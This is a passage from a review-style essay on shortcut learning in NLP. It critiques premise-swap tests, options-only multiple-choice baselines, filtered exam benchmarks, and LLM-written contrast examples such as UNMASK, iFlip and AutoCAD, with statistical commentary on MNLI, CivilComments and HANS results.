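Elazar and colleagues' question-only baseline for SQuAD2.0 probably overstates what the questions give away. Along with the question, the model got a passage from elsewhere in the dataset, with the correct answer inserted at a random point, and had to find that answer. An answer unrelated to the surrounding text may be easy to spot, and DeBERTa-large scored 98.5% on this task but only 89.6% on the real one. This weakens what otherwise looks like the best evidence that a dataset can have strong giveaways without its models relying on them, which is how Elazar and colleagues present the result.

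The swap may also be too easy for these models, because they copy answers from the passage and a random new passage will rarely contain the old answer. If any changed answer counts as a success, even a poor model will score close to 100%, so the score is much more informative if only "no answer" counts. The paper describes the measure both as a changed prediction and as accuracy on the new pairs, so it is unclear which answers count.

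A model that uses both sentences can also get a low score. RoBERTa-large was 95.7% accurate on PAWS, where a model that saw only one sentence did no better than always giving the most common label. RoBERTa-large must therefore have been comparing the two sentences, yet only 78.7% of its predictions changed when one sentence was replaced. This is probably because every PAWS training pair has high word overlap, so the model had never seen two unrelated sentences in training and had no reason to learn how to label them. Some of the unchanged predictions on MNLI could have a similar cause.

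### Training on swapped pairs

Elazar and colleagues also added swapped pairs, labeled neutral, to the MNLI training data. The share of T5-large's predictions that changed in the test rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%.

This shows that the failure is easy to correct, but not that T5-large had begun to use the premise more on ordinary pairs. It could have learned a narrow rule such as "sentences with nothing in common are neutral". The added pairs also raised the share of neutral examples in the training data from a third to 60%, which might make a model more likely to answer "neutral" in general. Testing the new model on premises that stay on the topic of the hypothesis, like those of Srikanth and Rudinger, would help distinguish these explanations.

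The researchers applied the same test to GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), prompting it with instructions and zero to three sets of MNLI examples, each set containing one example per label.

| Sets of examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.7% | 92.9% |
| 1 | 74.9% | 66.0% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 77.4% | 62.0% |

Another table in the paper gives 66.2% for three sets. Accuracy rose as the score on this test fell. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised MNLI labels from its training data. Memorisation could explain low scores, but not why GPT-3 scored so much higher without examples. GPT-3 may have answered "neutral" more often when it saw no examples, which would lower its accuracy and raise its score on this test.

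Adding swapped pairs to the prompt raised the score from 66.2% to 76.7% but cut accuracy from 77.4% to 66.4%. Four control sets, in which half of the examples were ordinary neutral pairs, gave a score of 69.3% and an accuracy of 78.1%, so the larger number of neutral labels explains only a small part of the effect.

Flan-T5-large allows a rough comparison between prompting and fine-tuning. With instructions and no examples, it was 86.8% accurate on MNLI, and 94.8% of its predictions changed after a swap. After fine-tuning on MNLI, its accuracy rose to 90.4%, but the share of predictions that changed fell to 77.1%. This fits the idea that models learn to neglect the premise when they are trained on MNLI.

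### Why two similar numbers led to different conclusions

RoBERTa-base averaged 73% on the hand-written SNLI premises, and Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that models do use the premise. Randomly swapping the premise changed 73.4% of its predictions on MNLI, but Elazar and colleagues concluded from this and similar results that models trained on MNLI are inattentive to the premise.

They compared their results with different standards. A model that ignores the premise would do very badly on the hand-written set, scoring far below 73%. But 73% is also well below what we should expect from a model that uses the premise, which should change its answer almost every time the premise becomes irrelevant, as models did on RTE and WANLI.

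The numbers also measure different things. On the hand-written set, RoBERTa had to give the new correct label, often after a fairly subtle edit. In the swap test, any change from the original prediction counts, and the new premise is usually on a different topic. A score of 73% is therefore less impressive in the swap test, even though only Srikanth and Rudinger chose examples with likely giveaways.

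Elazar and colleagues summarise the earlier conclusion as "no reliance", but Srikanth and Rudinger wrote only that the model overcomes giveaways in many but not all cases. The results are compatible if RoBERTa combines evidence from both sentences. It would then usually follow a clear premise, but rely on the hypothesis when the premise provides little evidence, as when the premise is random.

The studies share a model but no dataset. Elazar and colleagues considered SNLI but left it out because "neutral" was correct for only 70% of the 50 swapped pairs they read. SNLI's annotators assumed that both sentences describe the same scene. If one sentence describes a man pointing at a chalkboard and the other describes a person hiking with a big bag, the pair counts as a contradiction. A model could therefore be right to keep predicting "contradiction" after a swap.

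### Multiple-choice questions with the same options

Multiple-choice questions raise the same issue, with the answer options in place of the hypothesis. Language models often beat random guessing when they see only the options. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether this ability explains how well models do when they also see the question.

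The test requires pairs of questions with the same options but different correct answers. For example, two questions both offer "the sun" and "the rain" as options, but the correct answer is "the sun" for one and "the rain" for the other. A model that looked only at the options would pick the same one both times and score exactly 50%.

Writing good wrong options is difficult, so Balepur and Rudinger searched for usable pairs among 7,611 existing questions from six commonsense and science datasets.

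1. Treat every question as a point in a graph.
2. Connect two questions if the correct answer to each means the same as a wrong option of the other. The researchers compared meanings with sentence vectors and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.85, so "rain" could match "rainfall".
3. Find the largest set of connections in which no question appears twice, which is known as a maximum matching.
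4. For each connected pair, discard all the options except the two correct answers.

The second step is meant to keep the wrong option plausible by choosing one that someone has already used as a wrong option for a similar question. The procedure produced 820 questions, or 410 pairs. Three doctoral students compared 50 of the questions with versions that had a randomly chosen wrong option, and all three found the options taken from similar questions significantly more plausible.

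Balepur and Rudinger then ran 12 language models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, on the original questions and on the mined pairs. They reasoned that a model that owed its rank to the options would fall in the ranking on the pairs. None did. They measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs of models

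Twelve models make 66 pairs, so the value of 0.88 with five examples in the prompt means that only about four pairs changed order, and the value of 0.91 with ten examples means that only about three did.

The researchers conclude that none of the models is a "choices-only cheater", but their test can detect only a model that relies on the options much more than the others do. If all 12 models answered a fifth of the original questions from the options alone, they would all lose that advantage on the mined pairs and the ranking would barely change. The researchers could use the same data to count how often each model gives the same answer to both questions in a pair. Because the two questions have the same options, this would measure each model's reliance on the options more directly and separately from the other models.

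### Success without the question

Later studies found that the options in a multiple-choice question can reveal a lot about which answer is correct. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Qwen3-4B, options only |
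|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, version 2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |

MMLU-Pro extends MMLU with wrong options that a language model wrote, and these seem to have made the correct answers easier to pick out. Without fine-tuning, the same Qwen model reached only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues note that a model that also sees the question need not rely on the options in this way.

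Fine-tuning teaches a model the patterns of one benchmark. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, instead prompted 12 newer models, with and without written reasoning, on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Given only the answer options, all 12 models beat random guessing, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the prompt included the question, but in only 15 when it didn't.

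The researchers also read 180 of the reasoning texts for ARC and found that the models sometimes relied on superficial cues. In one case, the hidden question asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose "car engine" because the other options were kitchen items. When the researchers replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", the model chose "glass bottle". More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out options that were false regardless of the question, or tried to guess the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases it answered correctly and 9% of those it answered incorrectly.

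Guessing the question and then answering it uses much of the knowledge that the benchmark is supposed to test, so it is hard to call this a shortcut. The evidence depends on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its answer. The reasoning did pass some basic checks; for instance, GPT-5 could identify from the text which option the model had picked more than 90% of the time.

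Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, turned this distinction into a measure. They count a question as having a shortcut only if strong models can answer it from the options alone and their guess at the question doesn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, models could answer 83% of the questions from the options alone, but only 6% counted as having a shortcut. The 6% may be too low, because the study also found 47% of TruthfulQA online, and models may have remembered some of the questions rather than guessed them.

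If models used these cues even when given the question, they should score higher on the flagged questions than on the rest. Across 12 benchmarks, ten models instead averaged 73% on the flagged questions and 77% on the others, although the flagged questions could be harder for other reasons. Removing the flagged questions also left the models' ranking unchanged, but as with the mined pairs, that would happen if all the models benefited about equally from the cues.

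### Removing the questions a model can guess

One possible fix is to delete every question that a model can answer from the options alone. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried this on 11,990 four-option questions from an official exam for Ukrainian judges. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was given only the options for each question, in eight random orders. Ovcharov removed a question if Haiku picked the correct answer at least five times, which left 8,128 questions. On these, Haiku's accuracy from the options alone was 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing, but GPT-5.6's was 51.5%.

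Scores like these need a correction for position. Llama 3.1 8B got 29.2%, which looks like a small success until one learns that it chose option A 92% of the time and that A was correct for 29% of the questions. Ovcharov therefore works out what a model would score from its preference for certain positions alone:

expected score = Σ (share of answers the model gives in position j) × (share of correct answers in position j)

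For Llama this is 28.7%, which leaves an excess of half a point. The excess is 26.5 points for GPT-5.6, 24.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.5 for GPT-5.4 and 8.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the other models that played no part in the filtering, it is at most 3.1 points. Filtering with a weak model thus removes the questions that model can guess but leaves many that a stronger model can guess. Chandak and colleagues report a similar problem with GoldenSwag, a subset of the HellaSwag benchmark that other researchers had cleaned to reduce such guessing. Given only the options, Chandak and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on the original HellaSwag.

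The exam and its answers had been public since July 2024, so the strong models might have memorised them. To check, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked the models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases, so it had probably seen some of the exam. But it was no better at guessing the answers to those questions than to the rest.

The format of the options affected scores more than the filtering did. The four-option questions in LEXam, a collection of Swiss university law exams, list several statements and offer options such as "i and iii". GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% on these without the question, because the options mean nothing without the statements.

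### When models see both the question and the options

GPT-5.6 correctly answered about 96% of a sample of the filtered exam questions when it saw them in full, so it clearly used the question for many of them.

There is better evidence that models also use the options. Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the hardest problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, with and without options. The model scored much higher with options, and in 85% of the cases where the two formats disagreed, it picked the correct option but couldn't produce the correct answer by itself. Random guessing explains some of these cases.

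*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared five ways of presenting questions, using 27 models and 15 benchmarks. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how models perform without options, provided that the models finished reasoning before they saw the options. This suggests that models get information from the options when they can see them while reasoning. Some of this is legitimate problem-solving that also requires the question, such as substituting each option into an equation to see which one works.

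## Contrast examples written by language models

Writing a contrast example by hand takes a minute or more, and rules can only make edits that are simple enough to program. A language model can write contrast examples quickly and make edits too complex for rules, such as rewording a hypothesis so that it shares few words with its premise. The main difficulty is knowing whether the model changed only what the researcher wanted to change.

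### Early systems

Polyjuice (2021) was an early system for writing contrast examples with a language model. *AutoCAD* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on pairs of original and edited sentences from several datasets. The user chooses a type of edit, such as a negation, an insertion or a deletion. The edits aren't designed to produce sentences with a particular label, so people still have to label the results.

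AutoCAD does aim for a particular label, and it works in four steps.

1. Train a classifier on the task and find the words whose vectors have the most influence on its output for the correct label.
2. Mask those words.
3. Give a T5 language model the remaining text and a new label, and have it fill the gaps.
4. Keep the rewrite if the classifier predicts the new label.

In one original pair, the premise "A group of men riding bicycles in a line" entails the hypothesis "The men riding together". To make the label "contradiction", AutoCAD changed the hypothesis to "The men riding horses".

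Wen and colleagues first trained T5 to fill in masked words in SNLI sentence pairs, given each pair's true label. With this training alone, 42.2% of its rewrites had the intended label. They then added a penalty for restoring the original words when the label had changed, which raised the figure to 68.6%. However, the same classifier chose which words to mask and judged whether each rewrite had the intended label.

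Wen and colleagues built AutoCAD to produce training data. Its last step discards every rewrite for which the classifier's prediction differs from the intended label. This makes AutoCAD unsuitable for testing the same classifier, because the discarded rewrites are the ones that could reveal an error.

### Three requirements for a rewrite

A useful rewrite has the intended label, changes little else, and reads like normal text. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) uses a common automatic measure for each requirement.

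| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Intended label | Label flip rate, the share of texts for which a classifier's prediction changes after the rewrite |
| Small change | Cosine similarity between vectors that represent the original and the rewrite |
| Fluent text | Perplexity, based on how well GPT-2 predicts each word from the words before it |

For a text of *n* words or word pieces, perplexity is

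exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(word | earlier words) )

A perplexity of 40 means that GPT-2's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 40 equally likely words. Lower values suggest more natural text.

All three measures can mislead. Adding "not" barely changes a sentence's wording but can reverse its meaning, and a similarity score doesn't show whether an edit also changed something irrelevant. The flip rate is the most misleading for research on shortcuts, because it is based on the classifier's predictions rather than the correct labels.

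The *iFlip* system has a language model rewrite a text, checks whether BERT's prediction has changed, and tries again with feedback if it hasn't. On SNLI, three earlier methods changed the prediction for between 17% and 53% of examples, while versions of *iFlip* changed it for 44% to 83%. This is useful for finding edits that BERT responds to, but if the language model added a negation word that left the correct label unchanged and BERT switched to "contradiction", *iFlip* would count the edit as a success. To test reliance on a shortcut, the researcher needs to get the correct label from another source.

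### UNMASK's verification loop

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava use a second language model to check the label. They first find ten features in MNLI's statistics, all of which pass the screening test for both BERT and RoBERTa. They then remove each feature from training examples that have both the feature and its associated label.

1. GPT-4o receives a pair, its correct label and the features to remove. It must rewrite the pair without changing the label. The prompt forbids replacing a listed word with an unlisted synonym.
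2. The feature's line of code runs on the new pair to confirm that the feature is gone.
3. Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the original label, and a program compares the two labels.
4. If a check fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and a record of its earlier attempts, and tries again up to three times.

Writing the MNLI rewrites cost about $7, and checking them cost $0.23. Ravuru and Srivastava then ran the classifiers on each original and its rewrite and calculated the shift in probability:

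Δp = p(associated label | rewrite) − p(associated label | original)

A paired *t*-test compares the average shift with the variation between pairs:

t = mean(Δp) / ( s / √n )

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the shifts and *n* is the number of pairs. A feature counts as verified if the probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and a result this strong would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

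The originals are supporting examples, so the associated label is also the correct one. This test therefore measures whether the classifier becomes less confident in a correct answer, whereas the screening test measured errors on minority examples.

### Results on MNLI

Ravuru and Srivastava verified nine of the ten features for BERT and six for RoBERTa. They reached the same conclusion about each feature in all three training runs of each model.

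| Feature | Associated label | Odds ratio | Pairs | Average shift for BERT (points) | Verified for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Over 50% of words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Jaccard overlap above 0.4 | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
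| Word like "never" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolute words in the two sentences | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Existential" premise, negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| Conjunction in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
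| "Always" or similar in premise, "never" or similar in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The individual shifts varied a lot around the averages. The *t* value for the first feature implies a standard deviation of about 32 points, which is roughly what we would see if one pair in six lost 90 points and the others didn't change. The averages also don't show how many predictions changed, since a 15-point fall may change the predicted label if it starts from 55% but not if it starts from 95%. It would help to report the share of changed predictions as well.

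Probability is also an awkward scale for comparing features. In the model that Matton and colleagues use, changing a shortcut moves the log-odds by the same amount for every text. If the log-odds fall by 1, a probability of 50% drops to 27%, but a probability of 95% drops only to 87%. A feature can therefore seem weak because BERT was already very confident about the examples that contain it.

Ravuru and Srivastava describe RoBERTa as "immune" to the three features they verified only for BERT, because its average shifts were below three points. "Immune" seems too strong for tests with 47 to 78 pairs. One of the three features is also a special case of the negation feature, which they verified for RoBERTa. The code for the narrower feature checks for "no" or "none" in the hypothesis, and both words are on the negation list.

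### The feature with the highest odds ratio

The feature in the last row is the one most strongly linked statistically to its label, but it failed for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee that a model relies on a feature. That is true in general, but this feature is weak evidence for it.

Its average shift for BERT was −7.4 points, close to the −7.9 for negation words, which passed. Judging from the *t* values, its effect was slightly larger relative to the variation between pairs (0.32 standard deviations against 0.28). The outcomes differ mainly because the negation test had 421 pairs and this one had 27.

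Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the test was underpowered. They estimate that it had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of this size, but that figure matches a 5% significance threshold. At the 1% threshold they used, the chance is about 15%, and reaching 80% would take roughly 120 pairs. They still think the small effect suggests that the classifier doesn't rely on the shortcut, but it seems safer to call the result inconclusive. The lack of a significant effect in all three runs adds little evidence, because each run used the same 27 pairs.

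### Whether the rewrites kept their labels

A graduate-level reviewer read 100 rewrites that had passed both automatic checks, 50 from MNLI and 50 from CivilComments. The reviewer judged that 94 had kept their label and that 98 no longer had the feature. The audit didn't cover sentiment.

In MNLI, 45 of 50 rewrites kept their label, compared with 49 of 50 in CivilComments. The five MNLI failures were borderline cases in which the rewrite had softened the original, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". On a more lenient reading, all 50 MNLI rewrites kept their label.

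Even a 10% rate of label failures matters when the shifts are this small. The failures tended to move a pair towards "neutral", and a good classifier should then become less confident in the original label. If BERT lost 90 points on one rewrite in ten and didn't react to the others, the average shift would be −9 points without any reliance on a shortcut. Four of the nine verified features had smaller shifts than that. The true effect of label failures is probably smaller, since the cases were borderline, but the failure rate itself is uncertain. With 5 failures in 50, its 95% Wilson interval runs from 4% to 21%.

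The automatic check doesn't settle this either. Ravuru and Srivastava tested Qwen3-32B on 1,350 examples from ChaosNLI, a collection of pairs on which human annotators often disagree. The model's label matched the human majority label 80.3% of the time, and the model failed to reject about 16% of the wrong labels. The check is probably more reliable on MNLI because most of its pairs are easier.

### Removing overlap changes much more than overlap

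The overlap features had some of the largest shifts, but they are the hardest to remove cleanly. In one pair from McCoy and colleagues, the premise is that the judge was paid by the actor, and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". The two sentences share four different words, and the rewritten hypothesis may share no more than two with the premise. A suitable hypothesis would be "The performer gave the magistrate money".

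This is still an entailment, but recognizing it now requires knowing that actors are performers and judges are magistrates. A classifier might become less confident because the inference is harder, even if it never used word overlap as a shortcut. GPT-4o's prompt also allows larger edits when necessary, "even if it slightly violates the minimal claim".

A matched rewrite that uses the new words in both sentences could separate the two explanations. For example, pairing "The magistrate was paid by the performer" with "The performer paid the magistrate" restores the overlap. If BERT were confident about this pair and much less confident about the other, the unfamiliar words alone couldn't explain the difference, although the need to recognize synonyms still might. To rule that out, a researcher would need to test non-entailments, where high overlap should make BERT more likely to wrongly predict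 entailment.

BERT and RoBERTa had seen the original pairs and their labels during training. They may be unusually confident about those exact texts, so any rewrite could lower the probability. Rewrites that change a similar number of words but keep the feature would show how much of the shift comes from this.

### Features that share the credit

When a pair has several of the ten features, GPT-4o tries to remove them all at once. The whole shift is then attributed to each feature that the code confirms is gone.

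In one published example, GPT-4o's rewrite removes four contradiction features at once. The original hypothesis claims that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". In the rewrite, the temples "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". GPT-4o also removed "all" twice from the premise. The resulting shift counts towards all four features, although it can't show which of them mattered.

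The rewritten hypothesis still contains a negation, "cannot". It passes the code check because the negation list includes "can't" but not "cannot". If BERT responds to negation in general, this rewrite understates how much the model relies on it.

Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit can't hold every other property of a text fixed. They describe the shift as an upper bound on each feature's own contribution, because the edit removes other features along with it. The bound probably holds in most cases, but the "cannot" example shows that it can fail when a close substitute for the feature remains.

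### Why sentiment words failed verification

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the method to lists of sentiment words such as "stupid" and "terrible". They had enough examples to test five features on SST-2 and eight on IMDb. None passed verification, although all eight IMDb features had passed the screening test. The average shifts were only −0.26 points on SST-2 and −0.67 points on IMDb.

The shifts were probably small because GPT-4o had to preserve the sentiment. If a rewrite replaces "terrible" with another harsh description, BERT can still recognise a negative review. IMDb reviews also average 231 words and usually contain other evidence of sentiment. Ravuru and Srivastava expected small shifts because sentiment words are real evidence about a review, but removing real evidence should produce a large shift if nothing replaces it.

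The result suggests that BERT doesn't depend on the particular words in each list, but it doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment words. It also provides some reassurance about the MNLI results, because rewriting a text evidently doesn't always lower BERT's confidence. The evidence is limited because it comes from one training run of one model and nobody audited the rewrites.

Verification and screening can give different results because verification compares two versions of the same text. This removes the differences in difficulty and label quality that can distort the screening results, but only if the rewrite preserves everything else that matters.

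### Insults and identities in toxic comments

On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava verified all ten features for both models. The shifts, measured in the probability of the toxic label, are much larger than on MNLI. The table shows results for six of the ten features from one BERT run.

| Feature | BERT (points) | RoBERTa (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" | −66.8 | −65.6 |
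| Names of ethnic, racial or religious groups | −52.1 | −51.0 |
| Terms for sexual orientation | −49.4 | −47.6 |
| Religious keywords | −43.0 | −42.6 |
| Frequent use of "you" | −39.7 | −40.1 |
| Interjections | −24.3 | −28.4 |

These shifts also come from removing features together. Frequent use of "you" probably has almost as large a shift as religious keywords because comments that keep addressing "you" often contain insults too, and GPT-4o removed both. In a stricter test, GPT-4o removed one feature and left the others in place. Nine features still passed for BERT, while interjections failed (p = 0.068). This is better evidence that the nine features matter separately, but the shifts in the table don't show how much each one contributes.

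The largest shift has a simpler explanation, since removing insults may make a comment less toxic. "Only an idiot would believe this" is clearly an insult, while "Nobody sensible would believe this" is much milder. Some readers might still call the second version toxic, but it is reasonable for a classifier to give it a lower probability of being toxic.

The audit doesn't answer this question, even though 49 of 50 rewrites kept their label. The reviewer judged whether each rewrite had the same label as the original, not whether it was as toxic. A comment that all ten annotators would call toxic can have the same label as one that only six would. The audit also included only about five rewrites for the insult feature. A better check would be to have several people rate the toxicity of each original and its rewrite without knowing which was which.

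Removing identity terms causes a similar problem. If "Christians are all liars" is changed to "They are all liars", the sentence may still be toxic, but it no longer attacks people for their religion because "they" could be anyone.

For identity terms, adding the feature would be a cleaner test. A researcher could change "My neighbour brought us soup" to "My Muslim neighbour brought us soup" and see whether the probability of the toxic label rises. Both sentences are clearly harmless, so a rise would be hard to justify.

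### How often other studies got the intended label

Other recent studies have had people check rewrites by language models. In the largest comparison, *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used five models and two prompting methods to rewrite texts so that their labels would change. The texts came from SST-2, SNLI and AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. Ninety native English speakers then labelled 45 rewrites for each combination of dataset, model and method.

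In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language-processing researchers judged whether 282 rewritten claims were consistent with the originals. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), people checked edits meant to make a research paper's reasoning unsound.

| Study and texts | Purpose of the rewrite | Success according to people |
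|---|---|---|
| *Truth or Twist?*, SST-2 | Change the sentiment | 42–73% |
| *Truth or Twist?*, AG News | Change the topic | 62–87% |
| *Truth or Twist?*, SNLI | Change the label | 100% |
| *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* | Keep the meaning | 81.8% |
| *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* | Make the reasoning unsound | 90.2% |

The 94% in the UNMASK audit is higher than most of these figures, which makes sense because the reviewer saw only rewrites that had passed the automatic checks. The tasks also differ, since *Truth or Twist?* counted any change of label as a success, even if an article meant to be about business ended up about science.

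The 100% for SNLI is suspicious, and the study suggests that inserted keywords may have swayed the annotators. A fine-tuned BERT predicted a changed label for only 66% to 70% of the SNLI rewrites. The correct label for a rewrite also isn't always clear. One AG News rewrite was meant to turn a baseball report into business news, and it has the pitcher strike out "14 deals in 8 1/3 quarters".

Language models were unreliable judges in the same study. Human judges found that Llama 3 70B had changed the sentiment of 42% of its SST-2 texts with one of the methods, but when the model judged its own rewrites, the figure was about 86%. The judges that agreed with people most often were from a different model family than the model that wrote the texts and weren't fine-tuned on the dataset, which supports UNMASK's choice of Qwen to check GPT-4o. But even the best judges differed from people by an average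 of 22.8 points.

A correct label doesn't guarantee a small change, either. In the study of research papers, 90.2% of the edits had the intended effect, but only 79.4% were minimal. Removing a feature, which is the only kind of edit UNMASK makes, also seems to be harder than adding one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated the quality of direct rewrites by a language model at an average of 9.38 out of 10 when they added a feature and 7.97 when they removed one.

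### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to cancel out some of the unwanted changes. It measures how much a property such as positive sentiment affects the scores that reward models give to a language model's answers. A language model that rewrites a text to change its sentiment may also correct its typos, and comparing the original with the rewrite would then mix the effects of sentiment and spelling.

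Reber and colleagues address this by rewriting the text a second time to restore the original sentiment, then comparing the two rewrites. Both should have corrected spelling, so the main remaining difference is sentiment. They prove that the average difference is correct if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the property.

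The same approach could improve UNMASK. After removing a negation word, GPT-4o could rewrite the result to put one back. Both texts would then be in GPT-4o's style, and neither would have been in the classifier's training data. This would work less well for word overlap, because removing shared words takes much more rewording than restoring them, so the two rewrites would probably introduce different unwanted changes.

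Matton and colleagues fine-tuned language models to classify short biographies as those of attorneys or paralegals, using training data in which gender strongly predicted occupation. They reversed this link in the test data. They had Claude Opus edit the gender in each biography, then averaged each model's predictions for the male and female versions.

The performance measure was how often a model, given a random example of each occupation, ranked the two correctly. Without the edits, the models did so only 27% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Averaging over the edits raised this to 91%, close to the 94% for models trained on balanced data. The edits must therefore have kept most of the information about occupation. Names and pronouns can be changed without affecting a person's job, but changing the words that two sentences share can also change what the sentences mean.

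## Tests on prompted language models

A prompted language model classifies texts by following instructions, with or without labelled examples in the prompt. Its training data are usually secret, and are too large to search thoroughly. Researchers therefore have to define a minority example relative to data they can see, such as the examples in the prompt, a fine-tuning set or a benchmark.

These definitions can conflict. Suppose every negated hypothesis in a prompt has the label "entailment". A contradiction whose hypothesis contains "not" is then a minority example relative to the prompt but a supporting example relative to MNLI. If the model labels it correctly, it may not have used the prompt's shortcut, or it may have used the one in MNLI.

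The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes a related distinction between "instinctive" shortcuts, which come from the model's training, and "acquired" shortcuts, which come from the examples in the prompt.

Many of the tests in earlier sections still work, at least in part.

| Test | Use with a prompted model |
|---|---|
| Word counts, grammar patterns | On the prompt examples or a benchmark only |
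| Removing or planting examples | In the prompt or a fine-tuning set |
| Tracking examples during training | Only if the researcher fine-tunes the model |
| Challenge sets | Yes, but the model may have seen them in training |
| Partial inputs and contrast examples | Yes |

Tests that change the input need no training data, so researchers could swap premises for GPT-3 and hide the questions from GPT-5. But public benchmarks can give misleading scores. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes research in which models did better on public maths benchmarks than on equivalent questions kept private. Memorisation can also distort a test with contrast examples. If a model remembers the label of an SNLI pair and repeats it after an edit that changes the correct label, the error looks like reliance on a shortcut.

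### Shortcuts in prompt examples

A researcher can plant a shortcut in a prompt by putting a chosen feature in the examples that have one label, then test the model on texts where the feature occurs with a different label. This takes minutes and needs no retraining. It also gives "minority example" an exact meaning, because the researcher has chosen the whole reference set.

Song and colleagues review studies that planted letters, signs, negation words, whole sentences and writing styles as shortcuts. A shortcut can also be a concept. For example, the prompt might contain negative sentences that mention cities and positive sentences that mention countries, and the model must then classify a positive sentence about a city that isn't in the prompt. In several of the studies, planted shortcuts lowered accuracy.

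Lower accuracy alone doesn't show that a model followed the shortcut, since strange symbols in a prompt might distract it. A good control uses the same symbols equally often with each label. Counting how many errors match the label that the shortcut predicts also helps.

Song and colleagues report that larger models are often more affected by planted shortcuts. One possible reason is that they are better at learning new rules from a prompt, and a planted shortcut is such a rule. If every example about a city is negative, the examples fit both a rule based on the city and one based on sentiment, so only the instructions and the model's earlier training can indicate which to use.

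### The Shortcut Suite

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight models that are now old, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and three sizes of Llama 2. Their test set, the Shortcut Suite, has 3,000 MNLI pairs, three edited versions of those pairs, and 3,000 pairs from each of the three HANS types. They put the shortcuts in the test texts and used ordinary MNLI pairs as prompt examples.

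- The negation version adds a true statement such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis.
- The position version repeats a phrase such as "and red is red" five times, in different places.
- The style version rewrites the premise in biblical English.

Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 85.6% on the ordinary pairs, 54.3% with added negation, 67.4% with repeated phrases and 70.0% with biblical premises. The repeated phrases contain no negation, yet GPT-4 scored 18 points lower with them, so much of the 31-point drop with added negation may come from the odd additional text. Negation probably accounts for some of the drop, however, because GPT-4 also predicted "contradiction" more often in that version. The labels are also open to dispute, because a careful reader might not accept one of the added statements, "and history never change", as a universal truth.

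The next table shows accuracy on HANS, averaged over its three types. Each cell gives the score on entailments first and non-entailments second.

| Model | No examples | Three examples | Three examples, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 70.1 / 37.3 | 58.6 / 56.0 | 70.9 / 38.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 98.2 / 16.3 | 92.4 / 24.3 | 65.7 / 40.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 68.8 / 43.1 | 99.8 / 2.8 | 75.0 / 52.9 |
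| GPT-4 | 96.4 / 84.5 | 94.0 / 87.5 | 95.1 / 84.7 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, whether or not the prompt includes examples. On HANS, the Llama 2 results support this only when the prompt includes examples. Without examples, the 70B model, the largest of the three, did best on non-entailments, but with three examples it labeled nearly every pair an entailment.

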